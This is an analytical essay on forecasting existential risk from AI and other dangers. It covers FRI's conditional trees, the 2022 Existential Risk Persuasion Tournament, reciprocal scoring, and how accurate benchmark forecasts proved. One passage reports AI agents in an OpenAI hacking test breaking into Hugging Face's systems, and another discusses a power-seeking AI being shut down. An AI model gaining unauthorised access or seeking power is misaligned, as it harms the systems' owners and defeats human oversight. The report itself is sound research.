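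Yudkowsky's doubts about how people respond to imagined surprises apply here too. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would. This would test how well participants predict their own reactions. Testing accuracy requires outcomes that researchers can observe, such as the results of baseball games, on which FRI has also tried conditional trees.

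Filling in a complete tree may change a forecaster's overall estimate. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four leading indicators. On average, they put the probability of extinction at about 10% if all four happened and 0.3% if none did. Their overall average was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people accounted for the increase, one moving from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. At least seven months had passed since the earlier survey, so either the exercise or news in the meantime may have changed their minds.

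### When people think in different categories

A shared tree works only if the people using it think in roughly the same basic concepts, which *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* calls "primitives". In one example, a person who relies on "institutional competence" may see two questions as redundant, while someone else needs both. If a researcher gives them the same tree, one of them has to answer questions that don't match how she thinks. Her forecasts may then look like a disagreement about probabilities when the two people actually disagree about which concepts to use.

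The study offers some evidence that it is hard to judge which questions someone else would find informative. To save the experts' time, FRI asked five of its staff and collaborators, who all knew worried experts' views well, to predict which questions those experts would rate most informative. Their rankings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores. The experts ranked the question about AI buying things on its own second, though FRI had picked it at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had ranked in their bottom halves. The predictions for later questions were moderately good. With so few experts, some of this is noise, but if colleagues who talk to each other regularly do this badly, strangers are unlikely to do better.

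*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that two people each build a tree and then put probabilities on the other's. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether two events are separate. Each might also find something in the other's tree that they had never considered. Building separate trees is slower than giving everyone the same list, and the trees don't combine easily into one forecast.

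### Choosing questions without multiplying them

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a way of choosing questions that needs no conditional probabilities. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting company, developed it from techniques used in American intelligence. Analysts start with a broad strategic issue and list the "drivers" that influence it. They may divide these into sub-drivers before looking for "signals", which are specific events or measurements that forecasters can predict. If the issue were rivalry between the United States and China over AI, a driver might be access to advanced chips, and a signal might be whether the US government tightens its export rules by a certain date.

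Once the forecasts are in, analysts and subject experts combine them into a picture of the whole issue, a step the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls recomposition. The result may be a dashboard, a written summary or an index. Small biases in the forecasts can't compound as they would if analysts had to multiply a series of probabilities. Recomposition can also serve both an analyst who wants the individual forecasts and a minister who wants the overall direction.

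Issue decomposition doesn't require anyone to state in advance how much a signal matters, so two officials could look at the same dashboard and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error that anyone could point out. FRI's method requires people to commit to a number for each indicator, which at least gives others something to dispute. Analysts could combine the two methods, using issue decomposition to cover the main drivers and value of information to discard signals that wouldn't change anyone's mind.

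### The public question series

In August 2024 FRI put its ultimate question and four of the best indicators on public platforms, including in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), and asked for the probability of extinction if each indicator did or did not occur. The series attracted few people. By January 2025, sixteen forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, with a combined forecast of 7.9%. In December 2025 Manifold's market of the same name stood at 34%, with five traders. The study's superforecasters had estimated 16% and its experts 37%.

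The other 2030 indicator, Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024), stood at 40% in September 2025, after a 20-point change in one week. Manifold's version had been at 25% in April, but with only three traders. Because revenue must double over every two-year period, a single slow period is enough for the question to resolve "no", and it can't resolve "yes" before 2030.

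On whether an AI system will be shut down by 2050 after seeking power, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70% in October 2024 and Manifold's equivalent at 66% in May 2025. Both are well above the study's 38% from superforecasters and 54% from experts. For the fourth indicator, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) stood at 69% in December 2024, but it covers only whether the response would be insufficient if the deaths occurred. It isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 6%, which was for the deaths and the poor response together.

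Conditional forecasts can be hard to reconcile when few people take part. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, where apparently only two people had traded, put the chance of extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system and 13% if they didn't. It also put the chance at 13% if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. The overall probability must lie within both ranges, so it can only be 13%, which would require revenue to be certain to keep doubling and a shutdown to be certain not to happen.

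By late 2026, no AI system was known to have killed a million people or shut out citizens on anything near the scale the disempowerment question requires. The power-seeking indicator is harder to judge. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test of hacking ability it ran had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. A year before the break-in, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which isn't part of FRI's series, had a median date of July 2028. The middle half of their forecast ran from January 2027 to May 2030, so if the break-in meets that question's conditions, it happened about six months before that range.

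Hacking is one of the behaviours on FRI's list for the power-seeking indicator, but the question also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million to build. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training, and the question's wording makes it debatable whether that is enough. If it is, the superforecasters' 2023 answers imply that they should now multiply their extinction estimates by 2.4 on average, and the experts' answers imply a factor of 1.4. FRI could ask both groups now whether they have done so, without waiting for 2030.

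## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The extinction question at the end of FRI's conditional trees came from the XPT. For four months in 2022, the tournament paid superforecasters and specialists to make forecasts and try to change each other's minds about them.

### Participants, stages and prizes

The organisers looked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on each person's participation and accuracy. Two analysts decided who counted as an expert from applicants' publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

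The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also reported these numbers the other way round. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts is more likely to be right, because about 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, yet 78 answered a survey afterwards. If only 80 had started, nearly all of the 15 or so who dropped out would have had to come back for the survey.

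Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and in the third stage they moved to mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read what other teams had written and could revise their forecasts again. This order lets researchers see whether participants changed their forecasts because they had thought longer, talked with members of their own group, or talked with members of the other group.

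The tournament had 59 questions, some with answers due by 2024 and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100. They covered extinction and catastrophe, as well as nearer-term topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run and whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. FRI assigned each participant at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. The teams also wrote up the main arguments on each side. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

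Participants could win money for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon and for written arguments that persuaded others. Neither prize rewarded accurate forecasts about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030.

### How reciprocal scoring works

In the basic form of reciprocal scoring, the organisers randomly divide a group of skilled forecasters into two teams. Each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts on a question, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years. A team scores better the closer its prediction is to the other team's actual median.

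Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between a forecaster's answer *r* and the other team's median *m*. Her expected penalty is

(*r* − E[*m*])² + Var(*m*),

where E[*m*] is the median she expects and Var(*m*) measures how uncertain she is about it. Her answer affects only the first term, so she should report the median she expects. If she thinks the other team will study the question carefully and be right on average, that median is the same as her own best estimate of the truth. Honesty therefore pays as long as she trusts the other team.

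But the teams can also score well with a wrong answer. If everyone expects the others to say 50% without looking at the question, 50% is each person's best answer. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues, who recommended the method for existential risk in 2022, accept that collusion and lazy guessing could also be equilibria. They argue that good ground rules can make both impractical or unattractive.

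Keeping the teams apart makes it harder for them to collude, but their answers can still converge if they have all seen the same number. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so 5% was an obvious starting point for anyone who wanted to guess what others would say.

Karger and colleagues trace the idea back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Like the contest, reciprocal scoring rewards guessing the consensus, which is the main objection to it. If an expert puts the chance of extinction at 30% but expects the other team to say 0.5%, she scores best by answering 0.5%, and her forecast leaves out whatever she knows that the other team doesn't.

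The XPT partly avoided this problem by asking participants both for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only their predictions of other people's forecasts counted towards the reciprocal score, so the expert could record her 30% without losing money. But she also had no financial reason to get her own number right, except where working on it helped her predict other people's numbers or write a persuasive argument.

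Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock had tested reciprocal scoring in 2021. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), they randomly assigned respondents to answer by introspection, under a proper scoring rule, or under reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than introspection. It did slightly worse than proper scoring, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Respondents in the two scoring groups spent about the same amount of time on the questions and consulted about the same number of sources.

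This is good evidence that people will work hard when their score depends on other people's forecasts, but weaker evidence that two teams will reach the truth by predicting each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that the design was closer to proxy scoring, in which a separate estimate stands in for the unknown outcome. That estimate doesn't change when respondents become lazy, so the design can't show whether two teams would drift towards the same easy answer. Karger and his co-authors also ran a second study, on a question whose outcome nobody can observe. It demonstrates how to use the method but can't show whether the answers were accurate.

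Karger and colleagues call such measures "silver-standard" and say they should be trusted only if they prove useful, for example by predicting outcomes that researchers can check. FRI has some evidence that people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also better at short-range forecasting, but it is unknown whether they are better at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

### What the two groups predicted

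These are the medians for the superforecasters and for the experts in the relevant subject. The last column is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
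| Extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Both groups put the highest yearly risk of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. Dividing the increase in each group's median forecast by the number of years gives about 0.04% a year for superforecasters in that period and 0.23% for experts. After 2050 the figures fall to about 0.03% and 0.14%. The experts saw more risk in every period, so the two groups disagreed about more than timing.

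*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, where the gap on extinction is 2.6 for AI and 0.5 for nuclear weapons. But the experts' extinction estimate is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' in both cases, so AI stands out mainly because both groups thought it was the more dangerous of the two. The gap in points is useful for deciding how much to spend on each danger, but judging whether the two groups reason differently about AI in particular also requires looking at the ratios.

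The groups were closer on biological risks where history offers some guidance. Past centuries suggest roughly a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100. The superforecasters said 4% and the experts 8%, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought these lower figures reasonable given modern medicine. FRI asked about engineered pandemics only in a survey after the main tournament, because its funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information.

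The superforecasters' ranking of the dangers was unusual. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. They also thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord had given nearly the opposite ranking in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, but that should raise his nuclear figure more than the others, since a nuclear war could ruin civilisation while leaving many people alive.

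Survey respondents also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI in the tournament, and they gave 1% under this condition. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement. The survey question didn't define extinction in detail or limit the cause to AI, so the increases are only approximate.

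Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters still considered AI risk important. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that AI was a smaller danger than nuclear weapons but that too little money had gone to preventing it so far.

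People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. These subjects have little technical content in common, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from a general tendency to give high or low estimates.

### Good guessers gave lower risks

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, for every danger and within both groups. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. If skill at reciprocal scoring correlates with accuracy about the distant future, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers.

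FRI cautions that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know each other's habits without knowing more about the future.

The correlation within each group could also come from people assuming that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 0.4%, and everyone's guess about it falls halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4% and their own view. Someone who believes 10% will guess 2%, which is 1.6 percentage points too high. Someone who believes 0.016% will guess 0.08%, which is 0.32 points too low. Both guesses miss the median by a factor of 5, but if the score uses squared differences, the first person's penalty is 25 times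 as large. People with low estimates would then get better scores even if they understood other people no better.

The XPT's own results provide some support for this. In the journal version of the study, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk expected other participants' long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were. This error doesn't show that the proponents were wrong about AI itself. The top fifth of the experts was also a very small group, since the 80 experts were spread over several subjects.

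### Four months of argument

Participants produced more than five million words of reasoning and discussion. Avital Morris, writing with FRI in 2023, says that the team had expected the debate to bring participants' views closer together, but it barely did so on the questions that divided them most at the start, such as extinction through AI. When FRI followed up with a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their answers.

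Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be shown wrong. Participants would soon learn whether their forecasts for 2024 were wrong, but are unlikely to see their forecasts for 2100 scored. As evidence, Karger and colleagues point out that strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

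That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the proponents' stated view that the danger will come from systems much more capable than those of 2022. That view gives them no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. People who think AI risk is negligible can look for confirming evidence too, since nobody will score their forecasts for 2100 either. A more direct test would be to take near and distant questions on which people disagree equally at the start and see whether discussion changes more minds on the near ones.

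There are also more ordinary explanations. A participant who did the minimum of three hours a week for 16 weeks had less than 50 minutes per question for reading, forecasting and discussion. One participant commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and that team-mates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the details were no longer fresh. The team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another participant had often learned from people in conversation but could hardly remember changing a view in a written comment thread.

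Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the arguments over too many questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand causality, and who began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey referred him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. Addressing individual doubts this way would be hard to repeat with a dozen people and 59 questions.

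Morris and FRI responded by planning more structured debates, in which each side has to show that it understands an argument before answering it. They also wanted the two sides to agree beforehand on which near-term events would change their minds. The XPT's short-run questions had been little help with this. Experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction but gave similar answers to many of those questions, and an event that both groups expect by 2030 won't show which group is right about 2100.

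### Who the experts were

The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. If these rates applied to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained at the end, or nearly two superforecasters for every expert. One participant thought this imbalance had contributed to the lack of agreement, though less than other causes had. Because they left early, many experts made their last forecasts before hearing the whole debate.

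A reader of FRI's announcement argued that the specialists who joined might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader's reason was that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a much stranger decision for a busy specialist than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts as a hobby. The reader suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group for comparison, such as academics in unrelated fields. FRI did neither in the XPT, so the reader's explanation remains a guess. FRI does acknowledge in its report that the people who signed up can't be taken as representative of experts in their fields.

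The evidence of a link to effective altruism is firmer. According to FRI's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A share as large as the experts' could greatly affect the median. If every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the median for all experts would be at about the 86th percentile of those who hadn't. For superforecasters, it would be at only the 55th percentile.

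This is an extreme case, and attending a meetup is a weak sign of what someone believes. Some experts may also have gone to meetups because their work had already made them worried. Even so, the calculation shows that recruiting differently could have produced a much lower figure for the experts while hardly changing the one for the superforecasters. The published confidence intervals for extinction from any cause don't reflect this problem. They are fairly narrow, with an upper limit about twice the lower one for superforecasters, but they measure only how precisely the sample estimates the median of people like those who took part.

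Some critics doubted that the AI experts knew much about AI. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He could see only a small part of the tournament, so he may have missed better-qualified people. If he is right, the XPT compared superforecasters with people who had published something about the dangers of AI, and it can't show what people who build AI systems would have said after four months of discussion.

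Other participants complained about the quality of the work. One recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Others saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. One forecaster predicted that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Using the median limits the effect of a few absurd answers, but it doesn't help if most of a team copies a published estimate because checking it would take too long. However, Alexander points out that both groups gave sensible answers to questions with good historical data, such as those on natural pandemics and global warming. General carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between their AI forecasts.

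Readers also worried about how FRI asked its questions, because members of the public gave far lower chances of extinction when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results. FRI was already starting a project on how people forecast very small probabilities.

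The Unjournal, an organisation that pays researchers to review work in public, published two assessments of FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (both 2024). It later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check whether the journal version had followed the reviewers' advice. According to this check, some changes seemed to reflect their comments, but several major suggestions had not led to changes, including a request for more statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal warned that this assessment could be mistaken, or that the changes might not have been needed, and invited Karger and his co-authors to respond.

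### How much to update on the result

Alexander had put the chance of extinction through AI at 33% before he read the results. He considered several reasons to dismiss them and found most of them weak. One was that participants could not profit from predicting extinction, but most of the prize money was for other things, and he thought people with good records could be trusted to answer honestly. He also doubted that anyone would shade an answer between 0.4% and 3% to protect their reputation, because humanity's survival would hardly show who had been right. He was right about this, since surviving AI until 2100 is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts'.

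Alexander then asked whether the forecasts were out of date. Between summer 2022 and summer 2023, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. If the XPT's superforecasters had moved by the same factor, their 2.13% would have become about 5%. Alexander doubted that they would move so far, since most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. FRI asked a few of them again in May 2023, and their answers support his doubt. He lowered his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to between 20% and 25%, still around seven times the experts' figure and more than fifty times the superforecasters'.

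Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says that both groups may be wrong, but that a published set of probabilities lets people say where they disagree and by how much. The XPT does this well for the people who took part. Choosing between the two groups requires other evidence, and the tournament's short-run questions were meant to supply some of it. When those questions resolved, FRI found the groups almost equally accurate and saw no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

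## How short-run forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. (The tournament had 59 questions, so the figure of 172 presumably counts each deadline separately.) Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how accurate the participants had been.

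### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The questions used different units, such as dollars for the price of hydrogen and percentage points for an AI test, so errors couldn't be averaged directly. FRI therefore reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far a score lies from a typical participant's, relative to how much scores usually vary. The most accurate group scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had almost identical scores.

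Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group medians did better, with weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

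FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen. For those events, an answer of 0% scores slightly better than 3%, even if 3% was the better estimate. Standardising the scores can magnify this gap, because when nearly everyone's answer is close to zero, scores vary so little that a tiny difference in accuracy can amount to a whole standard deviation. The success of the no-change rule is therefore weak evidence about how to forecast a catastrophe.

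### AI moved faster than expected, and climate technology slower

The groups scored equally overall but differed greatly on AI. FRI examined the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long texts.

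| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group thought any of these outcomes was more likely than not, but the experts gave each one at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are far from independent, because rapid progress in language models would make all of them more likely. The experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times the superforecasters' if the outcomes were independent, but only two to four times as high if they amount to a single event.

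Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

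Both results may arise because specialists expect more change in their own fields than generalists do, whether or not they know more. Their forecasts would then be more accurate than generalists' when a field moves quickly and less accurate when it moves slowly, so their average scores could end up close to the generalists'. People who expect a technology to matter are also more likely to make a career of it. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the AI experts also expected some capabilities to arrive sooner and gave higher chances of large long-run effects such as very fast economic growth.

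The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people working on different problems. Building carbon-capture plants takes capital, permits and years of construction, whereas a single paper can suddenly raise the best score on a benchmark. Two climate questions are also too few to show a general habit among specialists.

The MATH forecasts offer some evidence that knowledge mattered too. In the summer of 2022, Google's language model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Around that time, the XPT's superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% by 2024. The AI experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had already heard about Minerva. By October, everyone could have read about it, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, but the experts' were still higher. Earlier news of Minerva can't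 explain this remaining gap as easily as the initial one, which suggests that the experts also expected faster progress from the same facts.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

XPT participants had been warned that forecasters tend to underestimate AI. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

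Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it reached 50.3%. The best MMLU score was about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than expected, but progress on recognising images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower.

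Some of the error on MATH was bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this limit might be why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range, but he was fairly sure the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026, made with software that didn't have this limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

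One reader pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on a new test start low partly because few people have tried it, so forecasters had reason to allow for a jump. The reader admitted that this was easier to see afterwards.

Steinhardt believed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd. He based this on what colleagues had told him and on his own impression in 2021 that the crowd was too optimistic about MATH, as he had no recorded forecasts from researchers. In 2022 he registered his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU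 result badly.

Steinhardt also tried to grade the XPT's participants, who had forecast 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. He used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the outcome. It gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. These chances should be about 5% for well-calibrated forecasts, so both groups were probably overconfident, the superforecasters more so. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. He was ranking his own forecasts among the others, and he used only two benchmarks, but FRI's later results also show that the experts did better than the superforecasters on these benchmarks.

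The contest can't show that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that they had. Steinhardt compared hallway conversations in one year with written forecasts in the next, made by people who had chosen to register them. He suspected that effort and self-selection explained some of the difference.

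### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect rapid progress can also be tested on their own predictions. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

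| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
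| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts show no consistent bias on benchmarks. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. This helped the forecasters somewhat, since about two-thirds of them answered after the announcement. The forecasts also covered only a year, a shorter period than most of the XPT's questions did.

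Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. The rating is a company's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is more closely related to catastrophic risk than a mathematics score is.

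One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### The first results from LEAP

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its recurring panel, LEAP, to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

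The error may be less serious than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar ones runs from about 15% to 58%, and the lower end is close to what experts had expected for 2026. A commenter also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem but had solved three between them, so ability may have risen less than the scores did. Still, the forecasters should have allowed for a lucky high score, which is more likely when the question asks for the highest score by any model on a small, changing set of problems.

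METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and calls the result the system's 80% time horizon. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked what the longest such horizon would be by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

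On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months left before the question closes at the end of 2026. The medians could still be right, but for the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by only about 10% in that time, after doubling in less than three weeks.

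In the same survey, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. In the earlier LEAP survey, by contrast, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagreed. If superforecasters now expect faster progress on some measures, a fixed difference in temperament can't entirely explain the gap on the XPT's benchmarks.

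### Do accurate forecasters see more risk?

FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens one argument for the lower risk estimates, which is that participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give them.

A correlation near zero in a group this small doesn't rule out a modest link. By a standard calculation, a sample of 169 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.21. For the same chance of detection, the correlation would have to be about 0.26 among the 110 or so people who seem to have stayed to the end, and nearly 0.5 in a group of 30 specialists.

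The accuracy scores are also noisy, because each person answered only some of the questions and several questions depended on the same events. Noise in a measurement pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero. If 40% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.19, and a study of 110 people would fail to detect it about half the time. The results still make a very strong link between skill and risk estimates unlikely.

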